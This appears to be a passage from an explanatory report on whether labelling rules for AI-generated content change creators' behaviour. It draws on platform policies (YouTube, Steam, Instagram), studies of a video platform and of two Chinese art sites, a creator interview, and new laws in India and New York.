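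YouTube now lets creators do more than appeal. In May 2026 it introduced its own detection system, and creators can remove the labels this system adds, though not labels based on more reliable signals. This protects artists wrongly accused of using AI, but it also lets anyone whose AI video has no readable mark delete a correct label. The share of labelled videos was much higher among those uploaded to YouTube from July onwards, so many creators either don't remove the labels or don't know that they can. The audit didn't record how many creators had removed one.

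### Has anyone stopped using AI?

If labels change how people make things, some creators should have gone back to working without AI. The same model predicts this for creators with hostile audiences. The studies of platform rules mostly measure viewers rather than creators. The TikTok study by Carney and colleagues, for example, doesn't show whether creators posted less AI content.

Li, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of AIGC Disclosure Policy on Video Consumption and User Engagement*, used a difference-in-differences design on another large video platform, comparing categories with a lot of AI video to categories with little. Plays and likes of AI videos fell after the platform introduced its policy. Yet labeled AI videos got more engagement than unlabeled ones, whether the creator or the platform had added the label. If the label caused the difference, creators on that platform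 lost engagement by hiding their use of AI. But creators who disclose may also make better videos, or platforms may find it easier to label videos that many people watch. The results are preliminary.

The nearest evidence on what creators do comes from two Chinese art sites. *Generative AI, Platform Stances, and Content Creator Behavior* found that creators became less active on Lofter after it launched an AI image generator, and more active on Graffiti Kingdom after it banned AI art. Neither site had introduced a labelling rule, but artists evidently react to what a policy suggests about a platform's attitude to AI. A strict labelling rule might therefore attract people who draw by hand, which would lower the proportion of AI work on the site even if AI users changed nothing.

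Half of new games on Steam now carry its AI label, so the label hasn't stopped developers from using AI. AI use might have grown faster without it, though.

Interviews give a better idea of why someone doesn't disclose AI use. In *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026), one creator describes using AI to extend magazine pictures to fit a layout for an Instagram account linked to a Korean broadcaster. The creator didn't disclose this because they considered the edits minor and feared that viewers would see an AI label, assume AI had made the whole post and scroll past. This is one person's account, so it doesn't show how common these reasons are.

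Instagram's requirement covers realistic video and audio but not still pictures, and South Korea's law doesn't cover people who merely use an AI tool. This creator's post was probably outside the scope of both rules, though it would look like concealment to an outsider.

Two of the newer laws could give researchers a cleaner test. Since February 2026, India has required its largest platforms to ask users whether a post is synthetic, so comparing declaration rates before and after would show how much a direct question affects disclosure outside academic conferences. In New York, researchers could count synthetic performers in advertisements from before and after June 2026 to see how many advertisers hired human models to avoid the label. The count would also have to include advertisers who kept the synthetic model but left off the notice.
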